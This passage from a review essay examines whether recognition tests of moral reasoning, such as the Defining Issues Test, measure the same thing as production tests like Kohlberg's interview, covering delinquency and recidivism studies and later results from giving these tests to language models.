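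On average, the participants reproduced Kohlberg's order. Boom and colleagues also describe a 1984 study by Walker, de Vries and Bichard in which the pattern of preference and comprehension remained after the researchers controlled for difficult language, so long or complicated sentences are probably not the main reason people favor high-stage arguments. Vocabulary is harder to rule out, because a short, simple sentence can still contain an abstract word that strikes people as wise, and the sorting study's instructions asked for the most "high-minded" statements.

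Participants agreed most about the low-stage statements and least about the high-stage ones. They could easily tell that an argument was childish, but had more difficulty telling a good argument from a slightly better one. This suggests that someone could do well on a recognition test by eliminating the bad answers. Suppose a dilemma has five items from Stages 2 and 3, four from Stage 4 and three from Stages 5 and 6. Someone who rejects the first five and ranks the rest at random will have an average P-score of 43, which is close to the averages for Stevens's participants aged 19 to 49. Real dilemmas have different mixtures of items, so the match may be a coincidence, but a P-score in the forties does not require much insight into postconventional arguments.

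Eliminating bad answers is a real ability, since a person who dismisses the threat of prison as a reason not to save a life has understood something. But it doesn't help in an interview, which offers no answers to eliminate. Elimination could therefore produce a large gap between the two formats in people who have neither tacit knowledge of Stage 5 nor a special liking for lofty words.

### Verbal ability

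*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two independent studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. In both, the adolescents scored higher on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) than peers of average ability and college freshmen four to five years older. The researchers attributed the difference to verbal ability. They could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from it, and they advised including a verbal test in future studies.

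This casts some doubt on the claim that recognition tests avoid the interview's bias toward articulate people. The DIT does not require respondents to write or speak, but they have to read six stories and interpret 72 terse questions, so strong readers may well do better. But verbal ability may also help people develop moral understanding by exposing them to more arguments. If so, controlling for verbal ability also removes some of what the test is supposed to measure.

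Verbal ability can explain why one person has a higher P-score than another, but not easily why the same person does better on the DIT than in the interview. It should help at least as much in the interview, where people have to compose their own answers. If anything, highly verbal people should have a smaller gap between the two tests than others.

### Faking and political content

If respondents can recognize better arguments than the ones they normally choose, they should be able to raise their scores on request. In an experiment published in 1975, McGeorge asked some students to fill in the DIT as someone with the highest principles of justice would, and others to fake a low score. Students could lower their scores but not raise them. This suggests that the students normally chose the best items they could identify. It also counts against the idea that anyone can do well by picking whatever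 sounds noble.

Emler, Renwick and Malone obtained a different result in 1983 when they asked people to imitate a political position instead. Students who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing took the DIT once as themselves and once as either a conservative or a radical would. Moderate and right-wing students had higher P-scores when they answered as radicals. The researchers concluded that the difference between conventional and postconventional reasoning in adults is mainly political. On their account, a conservative student can identify the Stage 5 items but does not agree with them.

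The two results are compatible. A conservative told to "be as principled as you can" may sincerely regard respect for law as the highest principle, so the instruction doesn't reveal which principles earn a high score. Being told to "answer like a radical" provides that information. However, higher scores in the second experiment do not prove that these students understood the arguments. They could have imitated a radical by choosing any item that questioned authority, as many postconventional items do.

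Rest and colleagues accept that P-scores are correlated with political views but deny that the scores measure those views, just as height and weight are correlated but different. They argue that moral development naturally changes people's attitude toward authority, from unquestioning support to a demand that authorities justify themselves, and that people who have made this change usually find liberal positions more congenial. They add that both left-wing and right-wing views can be crude or sophisticated. Conservatives can meet their definition of postconventional thinking, but moral theories that rest on a claim to know God's will cannot.

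That reply shows that a correlation with politics does not invalidate the DIT, but it does not explain why students could gain points by changing their political persona for an hour. A developmental level should be harder to fake. At the very least, the experiment makes low scores ambiguous, because a person may understand Stage 5 items but reject them and rank them low. Narvaez and Bock mention a likely case, Lawrence's 1987 study of fundamentalist seminarians, who had access to postconventional ideas but favored items about maintaining norms, which matched their religious beliefs.

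The problem may also affect production tests. In Stevens's sample, agnostics and atheists scored higher than Catholics on both the DIT and the open questions. Age accounts for some of this difference, since 82 of the 102 teenagers were Catholic. But if Kohlberg's scheme favors a secular outlook, it could do so in either format. Political content would then affect who scores high on both tests but do little to explain the gap between scores on the two tests.

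### Whether DIT answers follow the stages

Comparing a person's level on the two tests makes sense only if the DIT's items form an ordered scale. Davison, Robbins and Swanson (1978), in *Stage structure in objective moral judgments*, analyzed the answers of 160 students from junior high school to graduate school. The correlations broadly fit Kohlberg's order of stages, with neighboring stages more closely related than distant ones.

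Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, objected that the 40 oldest participants were seminary students and doctoral students in moral philosophy, who might differ from teenagers because of their vocation rather than their age. They repeated the analysis with 234 people, with an oldest group made up mostly of graduate students in education, and found no clear stage order. The oldest and youngest groups also had almost identical average positions on the resulting scale.

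Their results are a little less damaging than this suggests. They divided Stage 5 into two types, and five of their six sets of items came out in the expected order. The exception was the second type of Stage 5 item, which came out below Stage 2. They also used respondents' ratings of importance, and the ratings for each stage correlated positively with those for every other stage, evidently because some people rate most things as important. The P-score avoids this problem because respondents have to rank items against one another.

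*Stages of moral judgment development* analyzes 55,319 cases using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each part of a test and each respondent's position on the same scale. The order of the stages in the data fitted Kohlberg's order well, and the results were compatible with a single dimension of moral development. Its far larger sample makes it better evidence than either of the small studies.

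The difficulty of the stages also varied from story to story. A respondent might need a higher level of development to favor Stage 5 items about one dilemma than about another, so part of any gap between the DIT and an interview could come from the choice of dilemmas. A good fit to one dimension also does not show what that dimension is. If people with more education or more liberal views consistently preferred the higher items, the stages could fall into the same order. The analysis supports using the DIT as a scale, but it cannot show whether respondents understand the highest-stage arguments.

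### How much of the gap comes from the scales

Stevens's data show a gap in the opposite direction when the scores are grouped into low, middle and high bands. Stevens set the bands to begin at 100, 300 and 400 on the interview, and divided the DIT's P-scores at roughly 33 and 67. By this measure, 149 people were in the same band on both tests, 95 were in a higher band on the interview, where they produced their own reasons, and 27 were in a higher band on the DIT.

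This result depends on where Stevens put the boundaries, and the choice for the DIT was admittedly arbitrary. Only 11 people had P-scores above 67, whereas 43 had interview scores of at least 400, the score for pure Stage 4 reasoning. Lower boundaries for the DIT would reverse the result. The usual claim that people do better on recognition tests has the same weakness when it rests on comparing a P-score with an interview score, because the two scores alone don't determine which P-score corresponds to Stage 4.

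Changes to the interview made the tests even harder to compare. Kohlberg revised his scoring to remove content, which seems to have made the higher stages rarer. Stevens reproduces a graph of early interview results in which the stages most common among American 10-year-olds were almost the least common among 16-year-olds, and vice versa, so advanced reasoning appeared to be common by 16. The Harvard scorer used a 1976 manual to assess the Ottawa teenagers' answers, and they averaged below Stage 3. Testing different teenagers in a different country is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

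The DIT predates most of these revisions, so an item that counted as Stage 5 in the 1970s might match a lower stage in the final manual of 1987. The two systems can also differ on what counts as a change of stage. In Elm and Weber's example, one person thinks of cooperation in terms of individual relationships and another in terms of a network of institutions. Rest would place them at different stages, while Kohlberg would treat the difference as one of content. Experienced scorers could test how much these differences matter by expanding the DIT's Stage 5 items into full answers and scoring them with the 1987 manual. If many scored at Stage 4, much of the apparent abundance of postconventional reasoning would be due to differences in how stages are labeled.

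John Gibbs's tests avoid several of these problems. In 1982 Gibbs and his colleagues introduced the Sociomoral Reflection Measure (SRM), a production test designed as a written equivalent of Kohlberg's interview. Their 1984 work covered its multiple-choice counterpart, the Sociomoral Reflection Objective Measure (SROM). Both tests report an average stage, so researchers can measure the format gap by subtracting each person's SRM score from their SROM score.

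In the shortened SROM that Boom and colleagues describe, each question has four possible answers, from Stages 1 to 4. Respondents mark every answer that is close to what they would say, then choose the closest. The closest answer counts twice as much as the average of the close ones. Someone who marks the Stage 3 and Stage 4 answers as close and picks Stage 3 as the closest would get (3.5 + 2 × 3) ÷ 3 = 3.17, or a score of 317.

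This score can be compared directly with a written score, but a respondent who chose at random would average 250, halfway between Stage 2 and Stage 3. A child whose written answers score 220 could therefore gain 30 points on the multiple-choice test by guessing. Guessing would lower the score of an adult whose written answers score 320, so a higher multiple-choice score would be better evidence that the adult recognizes more advanced arguments than they produce. The highest possible score is about the same on both tests, and neither can show whether people recognize Stage 5 arguments that they do not produce.

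Rest's 1973 study is still the best evidence for a real format gap, because he used Kohlberg's stages for all three tasks and asked people to restate the arguments they preferred. Together with the later experiments, it supports a gap of up to about one stage between the reasoning people usually produce and the best reasoning they understand. The gap is smaller when measured from the best reasoning they produce. Tests of comprehension have not confirmed larger gaps, such as a high P-score from someone who speaks at Stage 3. Elimination, familiar phrases and mismatched scales could all contribute to these larger gaps, but no study has measured how much each one does.

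## Studies that compare people's scores with their conduct

Researchers can test the explanations of the format gap against people's conduct. If moral knowledge is mostly tacit, as Narvaez and Bock argue, people act on ideas they can recognize but not express, and a recognition test should predict their conduct at least as well as an interview. If people act only on reasons that come to mind unprompted, the interview should predict it better. Most of the studies compare teenagers who have broken the law with teenagers who have not.

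In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed 15 studies that compared the moral reasoning of delinquents and non-delinquents. In ten of them, the delinquents reasoned at a lower stage. Blasi noticed that the result seemed to depend on the test. Nine of the 11 studies with production tests found a difference, but none of the three with recognition tests did. If format made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that all three recognition studies would be among the five that found no difference. But three studies are very few, and they may have differed from the others in more than their format. This count also doesn't show how far apart the groups were.

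In 1983, Gavaghan, Arnold and Gibbs compared the two formats directly and confirmed that production tests were more likely to distinguish delinquents from non-delinquents. They suggested that some adolescents recognize Stage 3 reasoning before they can explain it or apply it to a new situation. For example, a boy might pick "friends need to be able to trust each other" from a list of reasons for keeping a promise. When his friends urge him to help steal a car, he has no list and would have to think of a reason himself. Gavaghan and colleagues based this suggestion on the zone of proximal development, which Narvaez and Bock use to defend recognition tests. The two groups disagree about whether people can act on ideas they can use only with help.

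The level of moral reasoning people show in a test may be higher than the one they use under temptation. In 1972 Kohlberg, Scharf and Hickey found that prisoners reasoned at lower stages about dilemmas set in prison than about the standard ones. Trevethan and Walker reported in 1989 that delinquents and other young people both scored lower on real-life dilemmas than on hypothetical ones. In 1984 Hains asked delinquents and other young people to answer as if they were police officers, and both groups scored higher than when they answered as themselves. People evidently have more than one level of reasoning available.

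### Fifty studies of delinquency

Geert Jan Stams and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2006, a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 50 studies with 4,814 young people. On average, delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations below non-delinquents (d = 0.76). With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen non-delinquent will outscore a randomly chosen delinquent about 70 percent of the time. The equivalent correlation is about 0.36. Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela later combined 72 studies in *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* and found a similar correlation, 0.34. The relation is well established, but many delinquents reason at a higher stage than many of their law-abiding peers.

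The size of the difference varied with the kind of study:

| What differed between studies | Larger difference (d) | Smaller difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Test format | Production: 0.86 | Recognition: 0.60 |
| Scorers | Knew who was delinquent: 0.92 | Did not know: 0.78 |
| Delinquents' intelligence | Low: 0.96 | Average: 0.50 |
| Custody | Most delinquents incarcerated: 0.82 | Not incarcerated: 0.52 |
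| Time in custody | 18 months or more: 1.34 | 6 months or less: 0.71 |
| Psychopathic disorder | Some delinquents had it: 1.16 | None had it: 0.72 |

*Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) cites the format result as evidence that production tests are more strongly associated with delinquency. But recognition tests also separated the groups, unlike in the three studies that Blasi found. As correlations, the results are about 0.40 for production tests and 0.29 for recognition tests, so the advantage of production tests is not overwhelming.

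Some of that advantage probably comes from the scorers. A scorer who knows that a boy is in prison might read his vague answer about loyalty as Stage 2, and the same answer from a schoolboy as Stage 3. This can't happen with a multiple-choice test. The average difference for production tests as a whole was 0.26 larger than for recognition tests. When scorers did not know who was delinquent, it was 0.78, which is 0.18 larger than for recognition tests. On this rough comparison, scorers' knowledge accounts for nearly a third of production tests' apparent advantage.

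Intelligence made a bigger difference than test format. Production tests require respondents to compose explanations, so they may penalize delinquents with weak verbal skills more than recognition tests do. Stams and colleagues concluded that the link between moral judgment and delinquency remains after controlling for intelligence, but this does not show that the extra 0.26 for production tests would also remain.

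To separate these influences, Stams and colleagues entered nine variables into a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. Only psychopathic disorder and institutionalization had significant effects of their own. The regression neither confirms nor rules out an independent effect of format. Two variables represented format, and they overlapped so closely (a correlation of −0.84) that a separate effect of either would be hard to detect. Nine variables are also a lot for 50 studies. The researchers found little sign that the overlap distorted their estimates, but the estimates could still be too imprecise to reveal a modest effect. They also had to leave out blind scoring, because 40 percent of the studies had no information on it.

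Custody is also hard to interpret. Young people who are locked up for a long time have few chances to make their own decisions or see things from other people's point of view, and both are supposed to help moral judgment develop. But people also serve longer for more serious offenses. Stams and colleagues also mention the possibility that some adolescents are detained partly because of the moral arguments they give for what they did. A boy who tells a judge that he took the money because he needed it might go to an institution, while one who says that he let his family down might go home. A production test would later pick up the same difference in how they talk, even if they had done the same thing, so it would seem to measure delinquency better than it does.

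Watts and Lilienfeld (2021) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of only 0.10 between psychopathy and performance on moral reasoning tasks. They concluded that the evidence offers at best modest support for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles. The large difference in samples that include psychopathic delinquents may partly reflect the severity of their offenses and the time they have spent in custody.

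### Who offends again

All 50 studies measured moral judgment and delinquency at the same time, so none shows that a test can predict later conduct. Delinquents may also have adopted their reasons after the offense. Krebs and Denton argued in 2005 that people use moral judgments to justify what they have already done. Studies of reoffending are a better test of predictive validity because researchers can score offenders' reasoning and then see who offends again.

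Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues (2011), in *Moral Development and Recidivism*, combined 19 studies with 15,992 offenders. Offenders with more mature moral development tended to reoffend less. The correlation was 0.57 for production tests and 0.16 for recognition tests. Suppose half of a group of offenders reoffend, and researchers split the group evenly into lower and higher scorers. With a correlation of 0.57, about 78.5 percent of the lower scorers and 21.5 percent of the higher scorers would reoffend. With a correlation of 0.16, the figures would be 58 and 42 percent.

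The 0.57 correlation for production tests probably comes from only a few studies, or a somewhat larger number of small ones. Measures of moral cognition, the category that includes moral judgment, had an average correlation of only 0.20. If the other measures in the category were all recognition tests, production tests would need about a tenth of the total weight to produce that average. If the others were all clinicians' judgments, which had a correlation of 0.10, production tests would need about a fifth. These estimates are rough, because such averages don't combine exactly and larger studies count for more.

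The average of 0.57 in the reoffending studies is also higher than the correlation of about 0.40 that Stams and colleagues found between production tests and delinquency. One would expect it to be lower, because everyone in the reoffending studies had already broken the law, so they were probably more alike than a mixed group of delinquents and schoolchildren. A few small studies can easily produce an unusually high average, and further studies might lower it.

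The way researchers measured reoffending also made a large difference. Its correlation with moral development was 0.32 when offenders reported their own new offenses and 0.09 when researchers used official records. If the production studies relied more on self-reports than the recognition studies did, some of the gap between 0.57 and 0.16 comes from how reoffending was measured, not from the tests. Self-reports include crimes that the police never discovered, but they depend on candor. Someone who openly gives selfish reasons in an interview may also admit to stealing again, while someone who gives respectable reasons may hide it. Official records avoid this problem but miss many offenses, which would weaken any correlation.

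The other results are hard to reconcile. The correlation was 0.21 for males and 0.32 for females, but 0.10 for juveniles and 0.16 for adults. Both figures by sex are higher than both figures by age, so the comparisons evidently draw on different sets of studies. The same could be true of the comparison between formats.

At least one study found the opposite. In 1980 Petronio reported that juvenile delinquents who returned to court within two years of starting probation had higher moral judgment scores than those who did not. Petronio thought the repeat offenders might be appealing to higher standards to make their behavior seem less bad. Stams and colleagues object that delinquents with less mature judgment are even more likely to make excuses, such as blaming the victim. Petronio's finding is an exception, but production tests do reward people for justifying themselves well, which is a reason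 for caution with language models too.

The results for clinicians suggest that listening to people's own reasons is not enough to predict their conduct. Clinicians can hear offenders explain themselves at length, yet their unstructured judgments predicted reoffending no better than recognition tests did. In *Assessment of moral judgment and empathy in young sex offenders*, clinicians' views of the offenders' moral judgment were not significantly associated with scores on Gibbs's written short form. If production tests do predict conduct better than recognition tests, the scoring manual is probably a large part of the reason.

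### Raising scores and reducing crime

If immature reasoning causes crime, programs that improve reasoning should reduce crime. Heynen and colleagues pooled results from experiments and quasi-experiments on programs for young offenders, many of which involved group discussion of moral dilemmas. The programs raised moral judgment by 0.39 standard deviations compared with control groups, but their effect on reoffending was close to zero (0.03).

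This is evidence against a simple causal account, but weaker evidence than it appears. Eleven studies measured moral judgment and 11 measured reoffending, but only two measured both. Most of the result for reoffending therefore comes from programs whose effect on reasoning is unknown. The studies also measured reoffending with official records, which had the weakest relation to moral development of any measure in the analysis by Van Vugt and colleagues. In a 1993 trial by Leeman, Gibbs and Fuller, the program did not immediately improve moral judgment, but participants whose judgment had improved were less likely to have reoffended a year after release. Their judgment might have improved because they were staying out of trouble. Two longitudinal studies, published in 1994 and 2005, found that moral judgment and delinquency influence each other.

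A test can predict conduct without measuring its cause. If the same home or school problems both delay moral reasoning and lead to crime, a low score can still help predict crime. But the prediction might fail for people with different backgrounds, and teaching someone to score higher would not make them less likely to offend.

### Which stages the tests can separate

Comparisons of format have a more basic problem, because the tests do not cover the same stages equally well. Gibbs's tests stop at Stage 4 and focus on the move from Stage 2 to Stage 3, which Gibbs thinks protects adolescents against delinquency. Adolescents grow stronger and more independent, and their friends offer them more chances to misbehave. Those still at Stage 2, who think in terms of personal advantage, have little reason to hold back when they expect to get away with something. Someone at Stage 3 also cares about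 mutual trust, and someone at Stage 4 has reasons not to harm strangers.

The DIT is poorly suited to detecting this change. It requires the reading level of a 12-year-old. Rest and colleagues also found that Stage 2 and Stage 3 items merge into a single group, which they call the Personal Interests schema. They say almost all their participants regard it as a way of thinking they have outgrown. Because the P-score counts only Stage 5 and 6 items, a delinquent boy who ranks only Stage 2 items and a classmate who ranks only Stage 3 items would both score 0.

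Stams and colleagues counted the DIT and Gibbs's multiple-choice tests together as recognition tests, so their average of 0.60 may understate what a recognition test of the lower stages can do. Beerthuizen's *The impact of morality on externalizing behaviour* examined the multiple-choice version of Gibbs's short form and found that adolescents with higher scores showed less externalizing behavior, such as aggression and rule-breaking. People's choices among ready-made reasons can thus be related to ordinary misconduct when the reasons come from the lower stages, though perhaps not as closely as written answers are.

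In *Bridging the gap between moral judgment and antisocial behavior?*, Oosterlaken (2013) gave 295 Dutch adolescents production tasks and, a week later, recognition tasks. The tasks covered moral judgment and related traits, such as self-centeredness. Combining the two formats made the relations between these traits and antisocial behavior considerably stronger. Oosterlaken had expected each format to contribute something that the other missed. But the statistical model estimated what the measures had in common, and removing the errors specific to each would strengthen the relations even if neither format captured anything unique. The improvement may therefore mean that both formats measure the same thing imperfectly.

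### The DIT's record with adults

The DIT has a better record in the areas for which Rest's team designed it. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful social behavior and professional decision-making. Chance alone would produce only about two or three significant results at the usual threshold, so the scores are related to at least some kinds of conduct. But a count of significant results does not measure how strong the relation is, because even a weak correlation is significant in a large enough sample.

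The strongest results concern politics. DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes. Together with measures of cultural ideology, the scores can account for up to two-thirds of the variation in opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech, women's roles and the rights of people accused of crimes. The correlations with political attitudes are higher than the 0.29 between recognition tests and delinquency, and most are higher than the 0.40 between production tests and delinquency.

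However, political attitudes are also measured by questionnaire, and the questions may overlap in content with the DIT. Someone who ranks individual rights above social order in the Heinz dilemma will probably favor strong protections for defendants too, so the correlation partly reflects people expressing similar opinions twice. The two-thirds figure is also for the DIT and the ideology measures combined, so it does not show how much the DIT contributes. Rest and colleagues respond that a review of more than 20 studies found that DIT scores still predicted outcomes after researchers accounted for political attitudes and verbal ability. This is broader evidence than the two studies of exceptionally able adolescents by Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow. It supports the view that the DIT measures something other than political attitudes and verbal ability, but a correlation with people's opinions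 does not show how they behave.

Rest and colleagues distinguish macromorality from micromorality, and consider Kohlbergian tests such as the DIT more useful for macromorality. Macromorality concerns laws, institutions and public policy, and includes conduct such as voting. Micromorality concerns how people treat those around them, for example whether they are courteous, loyal and punctual. On this view, a P-score might predict how someone votes in a referendum on defendants' rights, but not whether that person repays a loan from a friend.

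This would help explain why the DIT predicts political opinions well and recognition tests predict delinquency less well, without assuming that either format is better at predicting conduct in general. Many teenage offenses involve a failure of restraint toward a particular victim, and the DIT was not built to measure such restraint. But a defender of the DIT could use this explanation to dismiss almost any failure to predict everyday behavior. Researchers could test it by giving adults both the DIT and Kohlberg's interview, which can also identify Stage 5 reasoning, and then recording how they vote and how they treat people they know. If both tests predicted voting equally well and neither predicted everyday behavior, the kind of conduct would matter more than the format. If the interview predicted both better, that would support Gavaghan and colleagues much more strongly than comparisons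 of delinquents with schoolchildren do.

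## Language models on recognition tests

Tanmay and colleagues ran the first large study of language models on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of ChatGPT, as well as Google's PaLM-2 and Meta's Llama2-Chat. They used the Heinz dilemma and four others from the DIT. In the Newspaper dilemma, a principal considers stopping a controversial student newspaper. In the Student dilemma, students consider taking over an administration building to protest the Vietnam War. In the Webster dilemma, an employer decides whether to hire a member of a minority in a biased community, and in the Prisoner dilemma, someone decides whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life.

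Each of the four researchers also wrote a new dilemma with 12 considerations. Timmy, a software engineer, must choose between officiating at his best friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. Rajesh can rent a home in a vegetarian neighborhood if he keeps his meat-eating secret. Monica must decide whether to give her friend Aisha first authorship of a paper to which Monica contributed more. The country of Auroria must decide whether to share its inventions with a poor neighbor. The four researchers independently assigned a stage to each consideration, then discussed their disagreements and rewrote any consideration they could not agree on.

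The Heinz, Newspaper and Prisoner dilemmas each have three postconventional items, and the other six each have four. Over all nine dilemmas, the random baseline is 30.56 and the highest possible score is 96.67.

GPT-3 averaged 29.84, no better than chance. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, and the other models fell in between. Tanmay and colleagues cite surveys in which college students and average adults score about 40 to 46 and graduate students score 53 to 63. They concluded from this comparison that GPT-4 reasons at the level of a graduate student.

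GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions, so the researchers asked it only for a verdict and the four most important items. It often picked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. If the list had always been in the same order, this habit could have produced a very high or very low score, depending on which items were in those positions. Because the researchers shuffled the items, GPT-3 scored about the same as random guessing.

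### Scores on individual dilemmas

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for each dilemma from three of the models. The English scores below seem to come from the same runs as the 2023 study rather than from a replication, since GPT-4's average is identical.

| Dilemma | Random baseline | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
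|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 25 | 46 | 46 | 64 |
| Newspaper | 25 | 53 | 48 | 87 |
| Prisoner | 25 | 21 | 17 | 31 |
| Student | 33 | 56 | 53 | 57 |
| Webster | 33 | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Timmy | 33 | 71 | 68 | 68 |
| Rajesh | 33 | 61 | 69 | 41 |
| Monica | 33 | 46 | 60 | 64 |
| Auroria | 33 | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| All nine | 31 | 48 | 49 | 56 |

GPT-4 averaged 56, with scores ranging from 31 on the Prisoner dilemma to 87 on the Newspaper dilemma, where the highest possible score is 90. Tanmay and colleagues report that no model beat chance on the Prisoner and Webster dilemmas, but their table shows GPT-4 slightly above chance on both, and ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat below it.

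A model that guessed would score close to the baseline, so a score well below it suggests a preference for items from lower stages. On the Prisoner dilemma, the models favored Stage 4 items about maintaining social norms. On the Webster dilemma, they favored items from Stages 2 and 3, although every model agreed that the minority candidate should get the job. Khandelwal and colleagues call this underdeveloped moral reasoning. But people may also score lower on these two dilemmas. In the analysis of 55,319 human cases, the difficulty of each stage varied from story to story. Without separate human scores for the two dilemmas, it is hard to say whether the models did unusually badly.

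Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, also found ChatGPT appealing to law and order on the Prisoner dilemma. When Han asked for its reasons in an open question, the model said the man's neighbor should report him to uphold the law and the integrity of the justice system. Han then had it read Martin Luther King Jr.'s "Letter from Birmingham Jail", draw out the moral lessons, and reconsider the dilemma in light of them. The model changed its verdict and cited rehabilitation and the need to balance justice with mercy. This was one conversation, and the instruction to use the letter strongly hinted at the new answer. Still, it suggests the model could give postconventional reasons about the prisoner but did not do so by default.

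### The behavioral DIT

Han's main test was the behavioral DIT, a simplified version with three dilemmas: Heinz, Newspaper and Prisoner. After giving a verdict on each dilemma, the respondent answers eight questions about the most important reason for that verdict. Every question offers one reason based on personal interest, one on maintaining norms and one on postconventional principles. The P-score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which the respondent picks the postconventional reason.

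ChatGPT picked the postconventional answer 11 times, for a score of 45.83. This put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median score of 50 was one question higher. Random guessing would score 33 on average and would produce at least 11 postconventional answers about one time in seven. Because Han ran the test only once, the result is consistent with both ordinary undergraduate performance and lucky guessing.

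### The same dilemmas in other languages

Khandelwal and colleagues translated all nine dilemmas into Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili using Google Translate. Native speakers checked the translations, and the researchers translated them back into English to confirm that they had kept their meaning. The researchers then gave the translated dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat, again in 48 arrangements per dilemma.

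GPT-4 averaged 54 in Spanish, 53 in Russian, 49 in Chinese, 47 in Swahili and 42 in Hindi. The other models varied more. ChatGPT went from 51 in Spanish to 26 in Hindi, which is below the random baseline, and Llama2-Chat went from 49 in English to 30 in Swahili. The researchers could not test Llama2-Chat in Hindi because the text was too long for the model.

Even GPT-4's scores sometimes changed drastically between languages. On the Heinz dilemma, its score fell from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi, which is about chance. People's moral judgments can also depend on the language of the question, but a drop this large suggests that GPT-4 could not tell the Hindi items apart well enough to apply whatever preferences it had in English. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow had a similar worry about people, whose P-scores partly reflect how well they read. A low score in a language that a model handles poorly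 is therefore weak evidence about its moral reasoning.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

The revised DIT, or DIT-2, replaces the original dilemmas with five new ones, such as a father who considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse during a famine. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports DIT-2 results for seven chatbots. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest P-score, 72, and ChatGPT-3.5 had the lowest, 18. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o both scored 44, but their N2 scores were 47 and 55. N2 also counts how firmly a respondent rejects items from the lower stages, so ChatGPT-4o evidently rejected them more firmly than ChatGPT-4.

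The newest published scores come from *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, for which Han and Chua (2026) gave the DIT-2 ten times to each of four chatbots in the last week of August 2025.

| Model | Average P-score | Standard deviation over ten runs | Average N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 1.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 1.1 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 2.9 | 57.9 |
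| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 1.3 | 64.3 |

All four scored higher than GPT-4 had on the nine dilemmas in 2023, but by at most 8 points and on different dilemmas. Claude 4.1 scored lower than its predecessor, Claude 4. ChatGPT-4o's average is 15 points above its score in the earlier DIT-2 study. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, or the researchers may have worded their prompts differently. In either case, a single DIT-2 score is a poor predictor of a model's next score. All seven P-scores in the earlier DIT-2 study are even whole numbers, which is what one run of a five-dilemma test would produce. In one run, replacing a first-ranked Stage 4 item with a Stage 5 item on one dilemma adds 8 points.

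No one appears to have published DIT, DIT-2 or Moral Competence Test scores for any model released since August 2025. The nearest recent results come from other kinds of multiple-choice test. BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek's v3.2 scored 21, on a test of choosing the best and worst responses to problems about professional boundaries in medicine. The test is scored against answers that British medical ethics treats as correct, so the results suggest that these models readily recognize the professionally approved option. They don't indicate how the models would rank the items on the DIT, which has no correct answers.

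### Lind's test

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024) gave Lind's Moral Competence Test to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 50 times each. The average C index was 19.3 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 29.0 for ChatGPT 4.0. Rashid and colleagues describe both scores as medium, but 19.3 is low and 29.0 is sufficient by the bands that *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* attributes to Lind. Scores varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 for both models.

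Both models gave their highest average ratings to Stage 6 arguments. But their ratings also depended on which side an argument supported, and the P-score would not measure this effect. In one of the two dilemmas, workers take illegal action against their company. ChatGPT 4.0 gave the Stage 5 argument against the workers an average rating of 3.7 on a scale from −4 to +4, but gave the one in their favor only 1.0.

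*Insights into Moral Reasoning Capabilities of AI* found that people consistently did better than chatbots on the Moral Competence Test, but in the DIT studies several chatbots scored as high as college students or higher. These results are compatible if models are better at recognizing high-stage arguments than at weighing them equally on both sides of a dispute.

### Wrong options and changes of form

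A model may pick the best moral for a story because it understands the story or because the other options look worse. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition. For each story, a model chose the moral from five options. The researchers designed the four wrong options, called distractors, to attract models that rely on particular shortcuts. One was the moral of a different fable with similar characters, and another was a different fable's moral with traits of this story's characters added. A language model wrote the other two, one from the characters' traits alone and one from only the opening of the story.

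Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right moral 85 percent of the time and GPT-4o 84 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The smallest models scored between 28 and 47 percent. For nearly every model, the most common wrong answer was the moral based on the story's opening, which suggests that models sometimes settled on a theme before processing the ending.

When Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options," GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 30 percent and Claude's to 17 percent. The rest of the time, they picked a wrong moral. In a separate version, the researchers presented each moral alone and asked whether it was true or false. GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of the correct morals but also about a fifth of the wrong ones. In this true-or-false version, GPT-4o rejected about 21 percent of the wrong morals it chose over "none," and Claude rejected 38 percent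 of those it chose.

The DIT has no "none" option either. Respondents must rank four items even if they think none is of great importance. A model can therefore get a high P-score by preferring the Stage 5 items to the alternatives, without accepting any of them as a good reason. This can show up only in the ratings, which don't count toward the P-score.

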